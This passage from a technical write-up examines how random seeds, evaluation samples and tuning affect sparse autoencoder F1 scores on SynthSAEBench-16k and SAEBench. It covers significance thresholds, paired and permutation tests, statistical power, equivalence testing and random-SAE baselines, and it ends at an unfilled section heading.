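The F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.989 would both change slightly if someone repeated the experiments with new random seeds. Whether the gap between them is meaningful depends partly on the size of those changes. Random choices affect an F1 score at several stages, and most experiments vary only some of them.

### What can vary

The training seed determines an SAE's initial weights and the order of its training data. The loss has many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment can improve, so a different starting point can lead to a different SAE.

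The evaluation sample is the set of activations used for scoring. A latent that detects 90% of its feature's firings in the long run might detect 87% or 93% in one sample.

The synthetic model is also randomly generated, and everyone who uses SynthSAEBench-16k gets the same one. Another model generated with identical settings would give each feature different neighbours, and a method that happens to suit the published model might do a little worse on the new one.

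Researchers also differ in how much they tune their methods. This is a likely reason why Korznikov and colleagues got much worse BatchTopK SAEs on this benchmark than Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did. That gap is far larger than any difference that changing the seed seems to cause on this data.

How much of this variation an experiment captures depends on what the experimenter repeats:

| What the experimenter repeats | Training seed | Evaluation sample | Synthetic model | Tuning |
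| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | No | No | No | No |
| Scoring one trained SAE | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training with new seeds | Yes | Only if each SAE gets fresh samples | No | No |
| Training on newly drawn synthetic models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The whole project, by another group on the same benchmark | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The main experiment on SynthSAEBench-16k trained SAEs with five seeds at each L0. Chanin's later set of 35 SAEs had one training run per setting, so it doesn't measure how much F1 varies between seeds. Other experiments used different synthetic models, but those models also differed in the number of dimensions or the strength of correlations. Measuring the effect of the generator's seed alone would require keeping every other setting fixed.

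### Noise from the evaluation sample

We can estimate how much scores vary with the evaluation sample without running anything. The benchmark matches latents to features by their decoder directions, which don't depend on the evaluation sample. A new sample therefore changes only the counts of correct, missed and false firings.

Suppose a feature fires 100 times in the sample and its latent has a true recall of 0.9. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

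$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

That is a lot for one latent. But the benchmark averages over 4,096 latents, and if their errors are independent, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{0.03}{\sqrt{4096}} \approx 0.0005$$

F1 is slightly less noisy than recall. If the latent's precision is also 0.9, its F1 has a standard error of about 0.022, or 0.0003 after averaging.

A hundred firings is also a small number for this benchmark. The 4,096th most frequent feature has a target firing probability of about 0.36%, if the power law for firing rates is scaled as before, so it needs only about 27,000 samples to fire 100 times. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a million samples when they counted dead latents. In a sample of that size, the same feature would fire about 3,600 times, and the error in the average recall would fall below 0.0001. (The tree rules make many features fire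 less often than their targets, so the real figures are somewhat worse.)

The assumption of independence is wrong, but not by enough to change the picture. Some samples contain unusually many features, and the extra interference can make several latents fail together. Still, the 4,096 most frequent features fire on only about 0.6% of samples on average, so two of them rarely fire on the same one. Suppose that when two features do fire together, their latents' misses have a correlation of 0.1. The correlation between the two measured recalls is then only about $0.006 \times 0.1 = 0.0006$. Across 4,096 latents, even this tiny correlation adds up:

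$$0.0005 \times \sqrt{1 + 4095 \times 0.0006} \approx 0.0009$$

With 100 firings per feature, the noise from the evaluation sample would still be below 0.001, so a gap of 0.01 between two SAEs is very unlikely to come from that sample unless it was tiny. Anyone with the trained SAE can check the noise by scoring it on several fresh samples.

### Training seeds on the synthetic benchmark

A new training seed can change scores much more, because it produces a different SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted bands for their five seeds that extend one standard deviation on each side, and most of these bands are too small to see.

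Seed variation that is too small to see on the plot can't explain a large gap, such as the 0.15 lead of Matryoshka SAEs over BatchTopK at an L0 of 25. It could still matter for small gaps, because a band is invisible when it is narrower than the line drawn over it. If the vertical axis covers half of the F1 scale, a line that takes up 1% of the height would hide a standard deviation of up to 0.0025. Two single runs of the same design could then easily differ by 0.003 or 0.004, which is about the size of the differences that people now want to interpret. The released experiment code can be used to measure the spread for a given design, and five runs take less than two hours on one GPU.

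Averaging also helps to explain why the bands are narrow. Suppose the F1 of each latent varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that a latent might score 0.95 in one run and 0.6 in another. If the latents varied independently, the average over 4,096 of them would vary by only

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{4096}} \approx 0.003$$

The spread can be larger when something affects many latents at once, and dead latents are the most obvious candidate. At an L0 of 15, BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka SAEs had more dead latents than at higher L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that training gets stuck in poor local optima. The number of dead latents could well depend on the seed, which would change the score if dead latents count as zeros. A small difference in L0 between runs would also shift the F1 of every latent in the same direction.

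These bands describe the five architectures in the original test and may not apply to the AI agent's SAE or to one pruned with leave-one-out refinement. If leave-one-out scores vary slightly between seeds, the same threshold could remove more real firings in one run than in another.

### The same measurement on language models

SAEBench scores are much noisier. Chanin took a published SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and ran each test on it five times with different random seeds. The SAE stayed the same, so all the variation came from the tests:

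| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% |
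| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% |

The sae-probes benchmark is a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. The number of latents is how many latents a test uses or switches off.

Targeted probe perturbation has the same standard deviation, 0.010, with 10 latents as with 500. As a percentage of the score, the noise is 14 times larger with 10 latents only because the score is close to zero. A comparison of two SAEs depends on how large the noise is relative to the gap between their scores, and that gap is likely to be small too when the scores are near 0.025.

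The standard deviation depends heavily on the number of datasets. If each dataset adds independent noise, going from 5 to 113 should shrink it by a factor of $\sqrt{113/5}$, or about 4.8. For probes on a single latent, it fell from 0.009 to 0.001 on this SAE and from 0.004 to 0.001 on a smaller one, so the extra datasets could explain most of the improvement. The synthetic F1 score varies less for the same reason, because it averages 4,096 small tests.

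Chanin repeated the test on three other published SAEs, including ones for GPT-2 and Llama, and found a similar pattern. The noise in a given measure often differed between SAEs by up to a factor of two, and occasionally by more. For spurious correlation removal with 500 latents, the noise reached 27% of the mean on the GPT-2 SAE.

Scoring the same trained SAE again doesn't measure the effect of the training seed, so Chanin also trained 12 new SAEs, using three seeds for each of four Matryoshka variants. The variants differed only in how many nested group sizes, from one to four, the program drew at random for each training step. The test is realistic because researchers often compare versions of one design that differ in a single setting.

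He scored each SAE at nine points during training, which gave 108 scores per measure, and split their variance into three parts. One part is the difference between the variants' average scores. Another is the difference between seeds of the same variant, and the last is the change from one snapshot to the next within a single run. The table gives each part's share for some of the 34 measures:

| Measure | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
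| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraction of latents alive | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
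| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

RAVEL tests whether changing some latents alters one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, without altering its other attributes.

Even if the four variants were equally good, noise would make their averages differ a little. Chanin simulated that case and found that the variant share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only 7 of the 34 measures exceeded 0.20. Four were basic measures of reconstruction or live latents, and the other three were RAVEL disentanglement, sae-probes with one latent, and sae-probes with five latents.

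Sparse probing with one latent shows why repeating only the evaluation isn't enough. Its reseed noise is moderate, at about 1% of the mean, but in this panel 71% of its variance came from the training seed and 5% from the setting under study. If a researcher had trained each variant once, the differences in score would mostly have come from the training seed, and scoring the same SAEs again would not have revealed this.

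On nine of the 34 measures, each of the three seeds produced a different best variant. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If every winner were random, three seeds would pick three different winners out of four variants with a probability of

$$\frac{4 \times 3 \times 2}{4^3} = 0.375$$

Chance alone would produce that result on about 13 of 34 measures, so nine is no more than expected, as Chanin points out. On each of nine other measures, the same variant did better on all three seeds, and chance would produce only about two such measures. The measures overlap, so neither count is a proper test, but some of them clearly detect a difference between the variants.

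The shares are also imprecise because they come from three seeds, the minimum for such an analysis. For measures that keep improving during training, the snapshot share includes that improvement as well as noise, which makes the variant share look too small. Correcting these problems would not make a measure like sparse probing with one latent reliable, because the training seed accounts for the largest share of its variation.

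More seeds would help, but training takes a long time here. Each of the 12 SAEs took about three hours on an H100 GPU, or about 36 hours in total. More than 100 training runs on SynthSAEBench-16k would fit in the same time.

### Stable scores can hide unstable features

Two SAEs can have the same score and still contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. They matched the latents of each pair one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

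Only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in an SAE with 32,000 latents trained on Pythia-160m. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these had clear explanations, so they weren't just noise. The overlap was smaller in wider SAEs and in SAEs with more active latents per sample, and it grew with longer training.

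In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly explain how scores can stay stable when so many features change. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights, and recorded how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. Latents were much more reproducible here than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the SAEs were smaller and came from a different part of the language model, and latents had to match only in decoder direction.

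The unstable latents mattered little for reconstruction. They fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and switching off four times as many of them did less damage than switching off the stable ones. A score that depends mainly on reconstruction will therefore barely change when a new seed replaces them. F1 gives a rare latent the same weight as a common one, but it also stays stable, because the average doesn't change if a seed swaps one well-detected feature for another.

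SAEs trained on different amounts of data can also have similar scores but different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and several SAEBench scores came close to the reference early in that range. But BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B shared only 2% of their latents with the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, by Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent.

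This experiment varied the data rather than the seed, and the runs may have started from the same initial weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs of matched latents, the latents have the same position in both SAEs, which would almost never happen if the starting points were unrelated. The experiment is good evidence that SAEs with similar scores can have different features, but its percentages don't measure variation between seeds.

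Features can also be unstable because the data allow several equally good answers. If a group of features all lie in one plane, for example, any vector in the plane can be built from many different sets of directions, so two SAEs can settle on different sets. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The decoder directions of unstable latents filled fewer dimensions than those of stable ones. The main dimensions in one run also captured the unstable latents of other runs well, so the latents covered much the same subspace even though their individual directions changed with the seed.

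They then reproduced the effect in synthetic data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. On each sample, 8 features fired with equal strength. SAEs recovered the 80 general features in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly.

The experiment shows that this kind of geometry is enough to cause instability, though rotation within the plane can't fully explain it. A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so if each SAE had spread 20 latents around the plane, nearly every one would have matched a latent in every other run. The low match rate suggests that many of these latents pointed partly out of the plane or went unused.

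SynthSAEBench-16k contains no such groups. Its directions are all random, so its features resemble the 80 general ones. Training on it may therefore be more repeatable than training on a language model's activations.

The seed may also affect which features the SAE learns, because it has only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Suppose that 3,000 common features always get a latent, and that the remaining 1,096 latents track a random selection from 4,000 rarer features. Two SAEs trained with different seeds would share only about 300 of those rarer features, so roughly a fifth of the latents in each would track features that the other missed. Their F1 scores would still be the same if both SAEs detected their own features equally well.

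On synthetic data, it is easy to check whether SAEs trained with different seeds recover the same features. The true features are known, so a researcher can list the ones each SAE matched closely and compare the lists, without matching one SAE's latents to another's.

Even perfect agreement between seeds wouldn't prove that an SAE is right. In the GPT-2 experiments, standard L1 SAEs were by far the most stable, with 0.3% unstable latents compared with 10% for TopK at a similar L0. But they explained less of the variance (83% compared with 89%), and they usually rank near the bottom on SynthSAEBench-16k. SAEs trained with different seeds can all converge on the same wrong solution when the training objective favours it, as happens when a narrow decoder tilts a parent feature's direction towards its children.

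## When is a small F1 difference statistically significant?

A difference between two scores is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Researchers usually measure this with a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. The sources of chance that a test should account for depend on the claim being tested.

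When comparing two specific trained SAEs, the only source of random error is the evaluation sample. On SynthSAEBench-16k, this noise is probably below 0.001 F1. With enough samples, almost any two SAEs will differ significantly, including two training runs of the same design.

A claim that one method beats another is about all the SAEs each method could produce. Testing it requires training several SAEs with each method, because a single SAE's high score may be due to its random seed.

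Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, tested how often single runs of identical methods differ significantly in F1. They trained one neural network design for labelling text 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups, treated the groups as rival methods, and compared single runs from each. The difference was significant under a standard test on the evaluation data in 11% to 34% of comparisons, depending on the task. Choosing the best of 50 runs on separate data before comparing lowered this range only to between 9% and 29%.

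The test worked correctly. It showed that one trained network would probably beat the other on more data of the same kind, which was often true, but it didn't show that one design was better. When Reimers and Gurevych instead compared two sets of 25 runs, treating each run's score as one observation, the false alarm rate was close to the intended 5% on every task.

A better-known example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five that differed with a p-value of 0.0016. This is weaker evidence than the 100,000 copies, because ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways and the test covered the whole learning curve, whose points are not independent. But it shows that averages of five runs can look very different because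 of the seed alone.

### Why 4,096 latents aren't 4,096 observations

The benchmark's F1 score is an average over 4,096 latents, so it is tempting to run a test on the latents. This gives a very small standard error. Suppose the latents' F1 scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 within an SAE. The difference between two SAEs' averages then appears to have a standard error of

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{4096}} \approx 0.0011$$

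and any gap above 0.0022 looks significant. But suppose the average F1 also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.0027. Two runs of the same method then typically differ by about 0.0038, and 57% of such pairs would pass the test.

The test fails because latents in the same SAE share a training run. If one run ends with a slightly higher L0 than another, thousands of latents may lose a little precision together. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give the formula for averaging $k$ correlated scores, in their case from repeated training runs:

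$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one score and $\rho$ is the average correlation between scores. Only the first term shrinks as $k$ grows. In the example, a correlation of 0.0027 between latents is enough to produce the variation between runs. At that correlation, 4,096 latents are equivalent to about 340 independent ones, and a wider SAE would hardly reduce the variation.

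Latents are also the wrong unit for testing whether two trained SAEs differ, because the benchmark scores every latent in each SAE rather than a sample of them.

### A threshold for two single scores

Most published comparisons have only one score per SAE. Chanin derived a threshold for this case in his audit of SAEBench. Suppose each score is the SAE's true score plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two scores then has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2$, or a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If we knew $\sigma$ exactly, a gap would be significant above

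$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$$

because a normally distributed number falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean 5% of the time.

In practice $\sigma$ is unknown. Chanin estimated it by scoring one SAE five times, and the estimate, $s$, is rough. With only five scores, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times $s$. To allow for this, the test replaces the normal distribution with the wider t distribution. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, here the number of scores minus one, so 1.96 becomes 2.776:

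$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For sparse probing with one latent, where $s$ was 0.009, the scores of two SAEs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be significant. For spurious correlation removal with 500 latents, the threshold is 0.086, about a quarter of the average score.

Averaging $S$ scores for each SAE reduces the noise, and Chanin gives a general formula:

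$$|\Delta|_S^* = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

The text of his paper then gives thresholds of roughly $1.6\,s$ for three scores and $1.0\,s$ for five. These values don't follow from the formula:

| Scores per SAE | Degrees of freedom | t value | Threshold by the formula | Threshold in the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 2.776 | 3.93 s | 3.93 s |
| 3 | 4 | 2.776 | 2.27 s | 1.6 s |
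| 5 | 8 | 2.306 | 1.46 s | 1.0 s |

The printed values equal $t \cdot s/\sqrt{S}$, so the calculation seems to have left out the factor $\sqrt{2}$, which accounts for noise in both SAEs. Using the printed values would give false alarms in about 12% of comparisons with three scores and 14% with five, instead of 5%. The single-score thresholds in the paper's main table are correct.

The formula's $2S-2$ degrees of freedom are correct when $s$ is estimated from the scores being compared, pooled over both SAEs. If $s$ is estimated from the five earlier scores instead, it has four degrees of freedom regardless of $S$, and the threshold with five scores per SAE is $1.76\,s$.

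The same arithmetic works for training runs if $s$ is the standard deviation between training seeds, not between repeated scorings of one SAE. Suppose a design has a training-seed standard deviation of 0.0027, estimated from five runs. Two single runs must then differ by 0.0106, so 0.97 and 0.98 would be just too close together. Comparing one new run with the average of the five old ones is a little more sensitive:

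$$2.776 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}}\; s \approx 3.04\,s \approx 0.008$$

Both thresholds assume that the new method varies as much as the old one, which a single run can't confirm.

If the scores of 0.97 and 0.989 from the opening section are both rounded, the true gap is at least 0.0135, which exceeds $3.93\,s$ when $s$ is below 0.0034. The original five architectures may well vary less than that, but nobody has reported $s$ for either of the two newer SAEs that produced these scores.

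### A worked example

Suppose a researcher trains five SAEs, scores them, applies leave-one-out refinement to each and scores them again. The numbers here are invented:

| SAE | Baseline F1 | Refined F1 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.967 | 0.971 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.974 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.003 |
| Average | 0.9704 | 0.9732 | 0.0028 |
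| Standard deviation | 0.0027 | 0.0019 | 0.0008 |

Welch's t-test is the usual way to compare two separate groups. It divides the difference in averages by its standard error, without assuming that the groups have the same spread:

$$t = \frac{0.9732 - 0.9704}{\sqrt{0.0027^2/5 + 0.0019^2/5}} \approx 1.89$$

The p-value is about 0.10, so the difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the data at that level, runs from −0.0007 to 0.0063.

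But the groups aren't separate. Each refined score comes from the same trained SAE as the baseline score beside it. The paired t-test uses this and works only with the five differences:

$$t = \frac{0.0028}{0.00084/\sqrt{5}} \approx 7.5$$

With pairing, the p-value is about 0.002 and the interval runs from 0.0018 to 0.0038. The average gain is the same in both tests, but pairing removes the variation between SAEs. For example, SAE 2 is better than SAE 3 with or without refinement, and that difference has nothing to do with how much refinement helps.

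### When pairing is justified

Pairing helps only if the two scores in a pair tend to rise and fall together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B - A) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

In the example, the correlation $\rho$ is 0.99, so nearly all the variance cancels. A correlation this high is plausible for a step that runs after training, because the SAE's weights don't change.

A shared training seed is a much weaker reason to pair scores. Suppose someone trains a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with each of seeds 1 to 5. For a given seed, the two designs may start from the same weights and see the same data, but their different losses soon push the weights in different directions. Designs with different numbers of parameters may not start from the same weights, because they use the random numbers for different things. Unless the two designs' scores are correlated across seeds, a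 paired test has less power than an unpaired one, because five pairs leave four degrees of freedom while two groups of five leave about eight.

A paired test on uncorrelated scores still has the right false alarm rate, as long as the researcher fixed the pairs in advance. Choosing the pairs after seeing the scores can invalidate the test. In the table, the best baseline score happens to be paired with the best refined score, the second best with the second best, and so on. If the ten scores had come from ten unrelated SAEs, sorting each column before running the paired test would give the same pairs and the same p-value of 0.002. The correct p-value in that case would be 0.10, from Welch's test.

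A valid paired test can also make an uninteresting comparison. By the earlier estimate, the SAE that reached 0.989 might have scored only about 0.8 without leave-one-out refinement. A paired test would show a large gain from refinement, but nobody would use that SAE without it. It is more useful to compare the refined SAE with the best SAE trained to work without refinement, but their scores aren't paired because they are different networks.

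### Permutation tests and their floors

Both t-tests assume that the noise is roughly normal, and five runs are too few to check this. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that a test's error rates can be inaccurate when its assumptions are violated.

A permutation test avoids the assumption. If refinement made no difference and the ten scores came from ten separate SAEs, the labels "baseline" and "refined" would be arbitrary. There are 252 ways to assign five of each label to ten scores. In the example, 32 of these produce a gap of at least 0.0028 in either direction, so the p-value is 32/252, or 0.13, which is close to Welch's result.

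For paired scores, the test flips the signs of the differences instead. If refinement did nothing, each SAE would be as likely to get worse as to get better by the same amount. Five differences have 32 possible sign patterns. Only two, all positive and all negative, are as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

No set of five pairs could do better. Even if refinement raised every score by 0.1, the sign-flip test would still give 0.0625. Each design has a floor of this kind:

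| Design | Possible arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 runs against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 runs against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 runs against 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 5 pairs | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 pairs | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 pairs | 256 | 0.008 |

With three runs of each method, a permutation test cannot reach 0.05, so a nonsignificant result is not evidence about the methods. The minimum p-values for paired runs also apply to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences and has the same sign patterns. This is why Reimers and Gurevych recommend at least six runs for a threshold of 0.05 and say that 0.01 requires eight.

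The paired t-test's p-value of 0.002 is much lower than 0.0625 because the test also uses the sizes of the differences, which are all close to 0.003. Such regular differences are strong evidence if the noise is normal, but the extra strength comes entirely from that assumption. Training a sixth SAE would take about 20 minutes and would allow a significant result without assuming normality.

### How many runs are enough?

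The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, the standard rule is

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of runs per method, $\sigma$ the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the true difference. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

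*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this rule to reinforcement learning for language models, where scores had a standard deviation of about 0.05 across seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per method, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99. A synthetic benchmark takes far less compute. If the standard deviation is 0.0025, detecting a true F1 difference of 0.003 takes about 11 runs per method. All 22 runs take about seven hours on one GPU.

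The rule gives answers that are too low when $n$ is small, because it treats $\sigma$ as known. For a difference of 0.005, the rule gives four runs per method, but a t-test with four runs per method has a power of only about 65%. Five runs per method raise the power to just under 80%, and six to about 88%. For a difference of 0.015, the rule gives less than one run, but spread can't be estimated from a single run. When $n$ is this small, researchers should calculate the power from the t distribution or add a run or two.

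Estimating $\sigma$ from a small pilot also makes the required number of runs, $n$, uncertain. Because $n$ depends on $\sigma^2$, if the standard deviation comes from five runs, the number actually needed could be anywhere from about a third of the calculated $n$ to eight times as many.

In the worked example, an unpaired test would need about 11 SAEs per group to detect a true F1 gain of 0.0028 with 80% power. With five per group, the power is roughly 38%, so the Welch test, which was non-significant, was more likely to miss such a gain than detect it.

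More seeds also can't fix a problem that all the runs share. If a researcher tunes the leave-one-out threshold once and then trains ten SAEs with it, a lucky or unlucky tuning affects all ten scores, and the second term in Bouthillier and colleagues' formula remains however many seeds there are. They tested this on five machine learning tasks. Even on the most favourable task, averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights estimated a method's performance no better than two runs that were each tuned from scratch.

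Tuning every run separately took 1,070 GPU hours, compared with 21. But varying the data, the initial weights and every other random choice except the tuning took no more compute than varying the weights alone, and gave a better estimate. For SynthSAEBench-16k, the equivalent would be to change the training seed, the evaluation samples and the synthetic model together, which would require training the baseline on the new synthetic models too.

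### Showing that two methods are equally good

A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods perform equally well. The Welch interval in the example includes both zero and a gain of 0.006, which would remove a fifth of the errors at a score of 0.97.

To support a claim of "no difference", a researcher needs an equivalence test. The first step is to choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, before seeing the results. The test then checks whether the data rule out both a gain and a loss larger than the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (It is 90% because each side gets its own 5% test.)

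The unpaired interval in the example runs from about 0 to 0.0056. The methods are therefore equivalent with a margin of 0.01, but the result is inconclusive with a margin of 0.005.

If the scores are paired, the 90% interval is narrower, from 0.0020 to 0.0036. With a margin of 0.005, refinement is then both significantly better than the baseline and equivalent to it. These results are compatible because the whole interval is above zero but below 0.005, the smallest gain the researcher had said would matter.

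Showing that two methods have equivalent F1 scores takes about as many runs as showing that they differ. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires roughly $17(\sigma/\delta)^2$ runs per method, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of F1 across runs and $\delta$ is the equivalence margin, plus one or two more when that number is small. Two seeds are usually too few to show that an add-on made no difference.

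### Significant isn't the same as important

With enough runs, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore say that a method should also be "meaningfully" better, which they define by the probability that one run of it beats one run of the other method. They suggest a minimum of 75%, compared with 50% for two identical methods.

"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" used simulations to measure how often different rules for comparing two methods give the wrong answer. One rule compared a single run of each method and required a gain as large as those in typical published papers. It gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Requiring the same gain between averages of 50 runs gave fewer false positives but missed about 90% of meaningful improvements, because the threshold was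 too strict for averages. The paper's own rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.

In the worked example, if we treat the columns as unrelated and count each tie as half a win, a refined SAE beats a baseline SAE in 20 of 25 match-ups, or 80%. This is above the minimum, but five runs per method are too few to estimate the probability well.

This criterion suits noisy benchmarks, but it is a poor test of importance when the noise is low. It measures a gain relative to the noise, while users care how many mistakes the SAE makes. If F1 has a standard deviation of 0.0025 between runs, a true gain of 0.0024 is enough for a 75% chance of winning. If the standard deviation were a tenth of that, a gain of 0.00024 would be enough.

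Counting errors is more informative. The gain of 0.0028 in the example removes five to six errors per 1,000 firings, or roughly 9% of the errors at an F1 of 0.97 and a quarter at 0.989. Whether the gain is worth the extra computation depends on how the autoencoder is used. It might matter to someone searching a large dataset for a rare feature, but someone reading a latent's top 20 examples would not notice it.

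### Better than what?

All these tests compare a method with a rival or with zero. Zero is the wrong baseline for some measures, because a random method would score well above it.

Chanin built a random SAE for Gemma-2-2B and set its threshold so that it fired about as often as a published one. He compared the two on a reduced version of SAEBench:

| Measure | Published SAE | Random SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
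| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 |

An SAE with random weights scores 0.744 on sparse probing, which could be mistaken for the score of a weak but useful SAE. The published SAE scores 0.858, so training adds only 0.114. Heap et al., in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. In many settings, SAEs trained on random models got interpretation and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends that anyone proposing a new design routinely train three baselines on the same data with the same settings, with the encoder or decoder frozen or partly frozen.

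The choice of baseline can also reverse a conclusion about individual latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* (2026) studied a small network that forecasts the implied volatility of SPY, a fund that tracks the US stock market. Implied volatility is the amount of future price movement that option prices suggest. The usual methods found five families of concepts, such as interest rates and the fund's current price, that reappeared across training seeds. Classical regression on the latents also predicted four known market quantities reasonably well.

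To test whether the network used these concepts, the researchers changed the relevant latents and measured how far the forecast moved. Changing almost any latent moves the forecast a little, so a comparison with zero would make most of them look important. The study compared each effect with that of randomly chosen latents, matched to the ones under test. (It calls the single-latent version a leave-one-out baseline, which has nothing to do with leave-one-out refinement.)

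Only one of the five families passed: the latents for moneyness (how an option's agreed price compares with the current market price). They moved the forecast 4.49 times as much as the random latents did, with a p-value below 0.001. The other four families did no better than random latents. One interaction between two families also passed, with a p-value of 0.030 from 300 random pairs. If that p-value is the share of random pairs with an effect at least as large, about nine of the 300 had one. This is much weaker evidence than the moneyness result, especially if the study tested several interactions.

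In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo found a similar pattern with crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that learn shared features from two models at once. They compared a language model with a version fine-tuned on mathematics. Features specific to one version reappeared across seeds, but switching them off did not affect the task more specifically than switching off random features of the same size. With 100 paired comparisons, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

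Chance-level F1 is very low on synthetic data. A latent that fires at random as often as its feature has an F1 equal to the feature's firing rate, which is well under 0.01 for most features. The useful control for a small gain matches the proposed method in everything except its central idea.

For leave-one-out refinement, the control is to switch off the same number of latents by another rule. In the SAE that scored 0.989, refinement removed about a third of the firings. By the earlier estimate, removing a third at random would leave precision at about 0.67 and lower recall to about the same level, giving an F1 of about 0.67. Any sensible rule should beat that. A much harder control would remove the weakest third of firings by raising each latent's ordinary threshold until the L0 on SynthSAEBench matched. If that scored nearly as well, most of the gain would come from firing fewer latents,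 and little from the leave-one-out calculation. This control uses the same trained SAEs, so the scores are paired and it needs no new training.

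## What happens to significance after many variants have been tried?

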